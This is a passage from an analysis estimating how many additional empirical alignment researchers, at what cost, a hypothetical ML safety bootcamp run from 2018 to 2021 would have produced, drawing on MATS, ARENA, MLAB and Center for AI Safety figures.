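OpenAI chose its fellows for their promise in AI research, whereas people would have come to an alignment bootcamp because they were worried about AI. Early engineers with that motive whose careers are public, such as Ziegler and Olsson, mostly stayed near safety work, but they are too few and too successful to show how often such engineers stay.

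AI Safety Camp's alumni show a similar pattern. Its organisers once listed the jobs that participants from all its camps had taken in AI safety organisations. Excluding internships and student positions, the list has about 36 jobs and founders' roles, only three of them at OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic. But the organisers were raising money and had no reason to list participants who had gone to work on making chatbots more capable.

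The best available figure comes from MATS, which has surveyed its alumni and also traced their careers without relying on survey responses. In a 2026 discussion, someone from MATS gave a ratio of eight alumni in safety roles to one in capabilities. In the 2024 survey, the ratio was 56 to 1. Later cohorts and different definitions may explain some of the gap, but alumni who went into capabilities work were probably also less likely to answer the survey.

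Even a ratio of 8 alumni in safety work to 1 in capabilities work doesn't show that the programme did harm. Suppose that every alumnus in capabilities work is there because of MATS, but only one in ten of those in safety work is. MATS would then have added 0.8 people to safety work for every person it added to capabilities work. It would still do more good than harm if one alignment researcher offset more than 1.25 capabilities researchers. In 2023, MATS guessed that one offsets 5 to 10, and the person who gave the 8 to 1 ratio now thinks the number is probably closer to 100.

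All these guesses concern the median capabilities researcher, but the worry about a 2018 course is largely about exceptional ones. In the same discussion, a critic argued that if efforts to get people to think about AI risk are counted as the cause of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic being founded, those efforts have probably done great harm overall. Others replied that the same efforts must then also get credit for most of the work on making AI safe. A bootcamp for 28 programmers would have been very unlikely to lead to another OpenAI, but the harm if it did would be so large that guesses about the typical researcher are a poor guide to the course's risk.

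### Safety jobs at AI companies

An engineer on the safety team of a leading AI company may be doing both alignment and capabilities work. MATS said that alumni in such jobs generally described themselves as working on alignment, and that some also selected capabilities. Its 2025 figures don't help much, because in eight of the nine cohorts shown, at least 60 per cent of respondents are counted as working both at an AI safety organisation and at a frontier lab. That seems to reflect how the responses were coded more than where people work.

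The way roles are classified can reverse the result. If half of the safety roles in MATS's ratio were at AI companies and a critic counted all of those as capabilities work, the ratio would change from 8:1 to 4:5. Someone who thinks an alignment researcher is worth five capabilities researchers would still be pleased with that, but someone who thinks one cancels out the other would conclude that the programme had done slight harm.

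Job titles are a poor way to decide whether someone does alignment work. Ziegler worked on human feedback for OpenAI's safety team, but OpenAI later used the same method to train ChatGPT, which made language models far more useful to the public and drew a lot of money into AI. People in the field still disagree about whether the method has been good for safety. Ziegler also worked on GPT-3, which is capabilities work by almost any definition.

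A better approach would be to ask what the employer would have done without the graduate. If the company would have filled the safety job with another competent engineer, the graduate makes little difference either way. If the team would have been smaller, the graduate's effect depends on whether the team's work mainly made the company's models safer or easier to sell. This approach requires a good deal of judgement, but a count based on job titles also relies on judgement and makes it harder to see.

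### Whether the 2023 defence fits a 2018 course

In May 2023, Ryan Kidd responded to critics of rapid growth on behalf of MATS. He argued that most scholars would have worked in AI anyway, and wrote that the programme advertised mainly through channels where people already cared about AI risk. He thought it very unlikely that a cohort produced even one to five median capabilities researchers. By his own lower estimate, one additional safety researcher would make up for five of them.

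One reader objected that everyone now knew AI was the best field for money or status, so nobody needed a course to draw them in. MATS agreed that it probably wasn't adding to the hype. But it still wanted to keep out people who weren't motivated by the risks of AI, because access to mentors at leading labs could speed up their capabilities work, and because they might take a place from someone who was motivated by them.

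A course in 2018 would have been weaker on most of these points, because it would have drawn more people from outside AI and had fewer safety jobs to send them to. But it could have selected for motivation too. People who cared enough about AI risk in 2018 to spend weeks learning deep RL because of it were probably among the least likely to forget about that risk once they had the skills.

### Comparisons that past applications would allow

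Redwood could still compare the careers of MLAB's first participants with those of applicants it narrowly rejected. Applicants filled in a form, took online tests and then had an interview, so scores should exist for many of the roughly 500 people who applied. More than four years have passed since then, and a study could record how many in each group were doing empirical alignment work at the end of 2022, 2023 and 2024, and how many were working on capabilities.

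Redwood encouraged rejected applicants to try again, and some of them may have attended the August course. For those people the comparison would measure the effect of a seven-month delay, so the study should report their results separately. With 28 participants, it could detect only a large effect. But if half of the narrowly rejected applicants had got into alignment work without MLAB, it would be hard to argue that a lack of such courses had kept engineers out.

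Applications from 2018 would be more relevant. The most useful group is the roughly 140 people who didn't get into MIRI's AI Summer Fellows Program that year, all of whom presumably had some interest in alignment. If many of the programmers among them were working on AI safety by 2022, a course would mostly have got them there sooner. If most had gone back to ordinary software jobs and stayed there, a course could have added a good number of people to the field, provided that somebody had work for them.

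Employers would have to supply the other half of the answer. For each MLAB graduate that Redwood or ARC Evals hired, whoever made the decision could say who else reached the final round and what the employer would have done if the graduate had not applied. This would take a few minutes per hire, and the answers would be more reliable if employers gave them when they made the hire, before they knew how the new person had turned out.

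## An estimate of what a programme begun in 2018 would have added

A bootcamp of MLAB's size, run twice a year from 2018 to 2021, would have trained 224 people in eight courses of 28. On middling assumptions, about ten of them would have been additional researchers in 2022, and other defensible assumptions give anything from two to 33. That range is too wide to show whether the bootcamp would have been a good idea, but the calculation shows which assumptions matter.

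### The formula

The number of additional researchers in 2022 is

*A* = min(*N* × *p* × *q* × *s*, *K*).

Here *N* is the number of people trained, and *p* is the share of them who enter empirical alignment work by 2022. Of these entrants, *q* is the share who would not otherwise have been doing such work in 2022, and *s* is the share still in the field that year. *K* is the number of extra engineers that employers could have used in 2022. Only additional people count towards *K*, because the others had places in actual history. "Min" means that *A* is the smaller of the two quantities in the brackets.

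*Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research*, by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, uses a fuller model of this kind. The Center estimated how much research a programme's participants would do over their careers, subtracted what they would have done without the programme, and divided the difference by the cost. In its simplest example, ten undergraduates each have a 2 per cent chance of a 58-year career as a research scientist, which gives an expected 11.6 years of research.

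The Center's results for real programmes changed greatly as it added assumptions. Its estimate for a summer course in ML safety started at 64 research years. The estimate rose to 340 after the Center allowed for participants' career paths, ability and choice of topic, then fell to 6.4 after it allowed for changes in productivity, people leaving AI, and the lower value it put on later research. The Center called most of its inputs first-pass guesses. The inputs below are also guesses, but there are few enough that a reader can easily replace one.

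### What existing courses would imply

The organisers of the 2022 AGISF course thought up to 20 of their 342 students would not otherwise have been in the field. The same share of 224 is about 13. This rate combines *p*, *q* and *s*, because the organisers looked at people's careers two years later. But AGISF taught no engineering, and its organisers counted policy work and other jobs that an ML bootcamp wouldn't prepare people for. An engineering course might have done better, since it would have taught a skill some employers wanted.

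Redwood Research hired three of MLAB's 28 participants soon after the course. At that rate, eight courses would lead to 24 hires, though some of those people might have entered the field anyway. Redwood was a new lab looking for staff in 2022, and graduates of a 2018 course would have found few employers like it. But the three hires leave out people who found alignment work elsewhere and students who couldn't take a job until later.

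ARENA, a similar bootcamp in London, had a slightly higher rate in autumn 2024. By the end of the course, four of its 33 participants had full-time AI safety jobs starting within four months, equivalent to 27 people out of 224. Another 24 were pursuing such careers. ARENA's report gives no estimate of how many of the four would have got these jobs anyway, and the field had many more jobs in 2024 than in 2018.

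MLAB and ARENA therefore give only a rough idea of *p*. If 30 per cent of the 24 hires implied by MLAB were additional and three quarters of them stayed until 2022, the programme would have added about five people.

### Low, middle and high cases

The low value of *p*, 10 per cent, is close to MLAB's rate of immediate hiring. The high value, 35 per cent, is close to the share of AGISF and ML4Good alumni who went on to work in AI safety, mostly when the field was larger.

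The values of *q* are less certain. Of the 105 people who entered AI safety after AGISF, at most 20 (about 19 per cent) were additional. Arb Research judged that AI Safety Camp had plausibly changed the path of eight (38 per cent) of the 21 people who published for the first time. A middle value of 30 per cent falls between these two figures.

There is hardly any evidence on the value of *s*. Three of the twelve people who went from the AIRCS workshops into safety work had left their posts by the end of 2019, though two of the three posts were internships. This suggests a middle value of about 75 per cent.

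| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| People trained (*N*) | 224 | 224 | 224 |
| Share entering empirical alignment work by 2022 (*p*) | 10% | 20% | 35% |
| Share of entrants who would not otherwise be there in 2022 (*q*) | 15% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of entrants still there in 2022 (*s*) | 60% | 75% | 85% |
| Extra engineers that employers could have used in 2022 (*K*) | 20 | 40 | 60 |
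| **Additional researchers in 2022 (*A*)** | **2** | **10** | **33** |

In the middle case, about 45 of the 224 graduates enter alignment work. About 13 of these are additional, and ten of those are still there in 2022. The other 179 graduates never enter alignment work, which isn't an unreasonable result for a three-week course.

The next table varies one input at a time and keeps the others at their middle values. It also includes a case with only four courses, because the organisers might not have managed to run eight.

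| Input changed | Additional researchers |
|---|---|
| *p* from 10% to 35% | 5 to 18 |
| *q* from 15% to 50% | 5 to 17 |
| *s* from 60% to 85% | 8 to 11 |
| *N* from 112 to 224 | 5 to 10 |
| *K* from 20 to 60 | 10 throughout |

The share of graduates who enter alignment work affects the result most, but only slightly more than the additional share does. Slightly different ranges in the table would reverse the order.

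These two shares probably aren't independent either. Organisers who chose programmers already determined to work on alignment would place more of them, but more would have found such work anyway. With *p* at 35 per cent and *q* at 15 per cent, the programme adds about nine people. If the organisers instead recruited good programmers who had hardly thought about AI risk, *p* might be 10 per cent and *q* 50 per cent, which gives about eight. The high case needs graduates who are very likely to find alignment work but unlikely to have found it without the programme, so 33 is much less plausible than the middle figure.

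Finding 56 suitable people a year would also have been hard. More than 170 people applied to MIRI's summer programme in 2018, and some wanted to do theory. Taking 56 of them would have meant accepting about one in three. ARENA took about one in eleven in 2024, and even its participants rated the exercises 7.6 out of 10 for difficulty. A course in 2018 would therefore have had to advertise more widely, accept weaker programmers or run less often.

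### Places in the early years

The limit on places in 2022 has no effect in any of the three cases, since even the high case needs only 33 of the 60 places it assumes. The limits in earlier years matter more, because from 2018 to 2020 employers could have used only 5 to 15 more engineers at any one time.

In the high case, the six courses in those years produce about 29 additional entrants. If those who couldn't immediately find a place went back to other work for good, at most 15 of the 29 would have got in. The 2021 courses add about ten more. If 85 per cent of these 25 stay on, the total in 2022 is 21 instead of 33.

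In the middle case, the first six courses produce about ten additional entrants. All of them would find places if there were 15. If there were only five places, and nobody waited for another to open, the total in 2022 would fall from ten to six. Even these calculations are generous, because graduates who would have entered the field later would compete for the same few jobs.

Keeping in touch with graduates might therefore have been about as valuable as running another course. Someone who finished in 2019, found no alignment job and returned to a software job might still have applied to Anthropic in 2021 if an organiser had written to them about the vacancy.

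### Work gained by people who arrive sooner

The headcount leaves out the benefit of bringing people in early if they would have been in the field by 2022 anyway. The person-years they gain are

*N* × *p* × (1 − *q*) × *g*,

where *g* is the average number of years by which the course brings their start forward.

In the middle case, between five and six of a course's 28 graduates enter alignment work, and about four of them would have done so by 2022 without the course. If the course lets one of these four start eighteen months sooner and another six months sooner, it adds two person-years. The other two still have to wait for a job, so they start no sooner, and the average gain across the four is half a year. Eight such courses add about 16 person-years.

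Faster learning alone wouldn't produce a gain that large. ARENA's participants estimated that they would have needed 10.2 weeks to learn the material on their own, compared with four weeks of teaching. If the only benefit were the six weeks saved, the 31 people in this group would gain less than four person-years. To gain 16, a course would also have to get people to start learning sooner, or introduce them to employers they wouldn't otherwise have met.

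Some evidence suggests that keen people can benefit from such a push. When MATS asked scholars in one winter cohort how they might otherwise have spent the winter, 24 per cent mentioned independent alignment research without a mentor and 13 per cent mentioned independent alignment research with a mentor. Scholars could give several answers, so between 24 and 37 per cent would have been doing alignment research in some form. Most of the others would presumably have been doing something else that winter, even if many would have come to alignment later.

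The additional entrants do some work too. If the 13 in the middle case averaged two years each by the end of 2022, they would contribute 26 person-years. But the two groups have to share the early places. Adding up the extra engineers that employers could have used in 2018, 2019 and 2020 gives room for 15 to 40 person-years. (Adding the years together is fine here, because an engineer who fills a job for three years does three person-years of work.)

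The Center for AI Safety valued research 20 per cent less for each year of delay, which makes a year of work in 2019 worth nearly two in 2022. It reasoned that research fields often grow exponentially at the start, so early researchers have more influence on a field's direction. If research instead became 20 per cent more valuable each year because models were improving, a year of work in 2019 would be worth about seven months in 2022.

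The Center acknowledged that there was no consensus on this. It defended its preference for early work partly by arguing that research on existing language models should still apply to their successors. This argument is reasonable for language models but weaker for the deep RL experiments that most of these engineers would have run in 2019. Their early years might have been more valuable for the practice than for the results.

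### Compared with the field in 2022

*Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* puts the number of technical researchers in 2022 at 277, with a range of 99 to 558. Ten more would have increased that number by under 4 per cent, and 33 more by 12 per cent. If the empirical part of the field had about 150 people, ten more would have made it nearly 7 per cent larger.

The field was also growing quickly. The estimate includes a model in which the number of technical researchers grows by about 28 per cent a year. At that rate, the field would have added ten people in about two months and 33 in five or six months. The model is crude, since it assumes that each organisation grew linearly from its founding to its size in 2022. But *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) implies a similar rate, about 26 per cent a year, from 2022 to 2025.

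Ten people look more important when compared with the shortage. If employers could have used 20 to 60 more engineers in 2022, ten would have filled between a sixth and half of the gap. The additional people would also have made a larger difference earlier. In the middle case, there would have been about eight more researchers at the end of 2020, if they all found places. The whole technical field had about 50 people that year, according to a Vox article.

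### What the programme would have cost

Redwood doesn't seem to have published what MLAB cost, so ARENA is the best guide. Open Philanthropy's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator AI Safety Technical Program 2024* (2024) describes a grant of £245,895, or about $318,000. If the grant paid only for the 33 people in the autumn 2024 course, each place cost about $9,600. A reader of ARENA's report, not ARENA itself, connected the grant with that course.

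ARENA paid for travel and accommodation but gave participants no stipend. MLAB paid for travel, housing and food, and was shorter, but it was in Berkeley. Open Philanthropy separately recommended $284,629 to the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative for ML bootcamps in Berkeley and Cambridge, Massachusetts, and for a student research programme. Open Philanthropy gave no participant numbers, but if the money had paid only for two bootcamps of 28 people each, a place would have cost about $5,000.

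At $10,000 a place, 224 places would have cost $2.24 million. At $5,000 to $20,000 a place, the total would have been between $1.1 million and $4.5 million, not adjusted for inflation. The table shows what $2.24 million would have bought instead.

| Alternative | What $2.24 million would have bought |
|---|---|
| MIRI's retraining grants | About 45 people, at $50,000 each |
| Open Philanthropy's 2018 PhD fellowships | 12 or 13 fellows for up to five years |
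| Redwood's highest-paid technical staff | 6 to 11 years of salary |
| Redwood's total spending in 2022 | About nine weeks |

In 2022 Redwood spent $12.76 million, some of it on running a shared office, and its highest-paid technical staff earned between about $212,000 and $385,000 each, according to tax filings in ProPublica's *Redwood Research Group Inc*. Open Philanthropy recommended four grants totalling $9.42 million for Redwood's general support, about four times the estimated cost of the whole bootcamp programme. A funder on that scale could have afforded the programme without giving up much else.

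In the middle case, the programme would have cost about $220,000 for each additional researcher still in the field in 2022, roughly what Redwood paid one of these employees for a year. The figure is about $1.1 million in the low case and about $67,000 in the high case. A bootcamp looks expensive next to AGISF, which spent about £7,500 for each of the 20 people it may have added, but AGISF wasn't trying to produce engineers.

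The bootcamp compares well with MIRI's retraining grants. In the middle case, it costs $50,000 per graduate who enters alignment work. MIRI's two completed grants cost perhaps $100,000 and led to one safety job, though two people are too few for a reliable comparison.

The Center for AI Safety's estimates are less favourable to courses. It estimated that its summer course produced 19 quality-adjusted research years per million dollars, compared with 35 for funding a doctoral student directly and 170 for funding a scientist. However, the Center assumed that the student and the scientist were each ten times as able as the average ML researcher, and that without the money they would have worked on something of little relevance to safety. A funder who could find such people should probably have funded them first.

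Besides money, the courses would have needed scarce engineers as teachers. With four teachers at each three-week course, eight courses would have taken 96 weeks of their time, or about two person-years, plus the time to prepare the curriculum. This is small next to the 16 person-years gained by people arriving sooner, but most of those gains would have come later, and safety teams had few engineers to spare in 2018.

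### Quality, founders, mentors and harm

The formula counts every researcher equally, but the Center for AI Safety counted an engineer as a tenth of a research scientist and a professor as ten scientists. With those weights, the ten additional people in the middle case would count as one scientist if they all remained engineers. That seems much too low for a lab whose scientists were waiting for someone to build their experiments, but more reasonable for a lab whose engineers had nobody to direct them. The total value might also depend mostly on whether the ten included someone as able as Ziegler.

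A single founder could change the result considerably. If each of the 45 entrants in the middle case had a 1 per cent chance of founding an organisation that would not otherwise have existed, and it was the size of Redwood in 2022 (12 researchers), this would add about five more people on average. The true gain would be smaller, because some of the staff would otherwise have done alignment work elsewhere.

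Mentors would mostly appear after 2022, so a 2022 count leaves out nearly all of their effect. In the middle case, however, only about eight additional people would have been in the field by the end of 2020, and some of them would have left or preferred not to manage anyone.

Graduates who go into capabilities work could cancel out these benefits. If one alignment researcher offsets five capabilities researchers, the ten additional people in the middle case offset 50. The programme would then do harm on balance only if it led more than 50 of the other 179 graduates, or 28 per cent, into capabilities work. If one alignment researcher offsets only one capabilities researcher, the threshold falls to ten graduates, or about 6 per cent.

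The gain is much easier to cancel in the low case, where the programme adds two alignment researchers. If one extra capabilities researcher offsets one alignment researcher, it would take only two among the roughly 200 other graduates to cancel the gain. Even if it takes five to offset one, ten would be enough.
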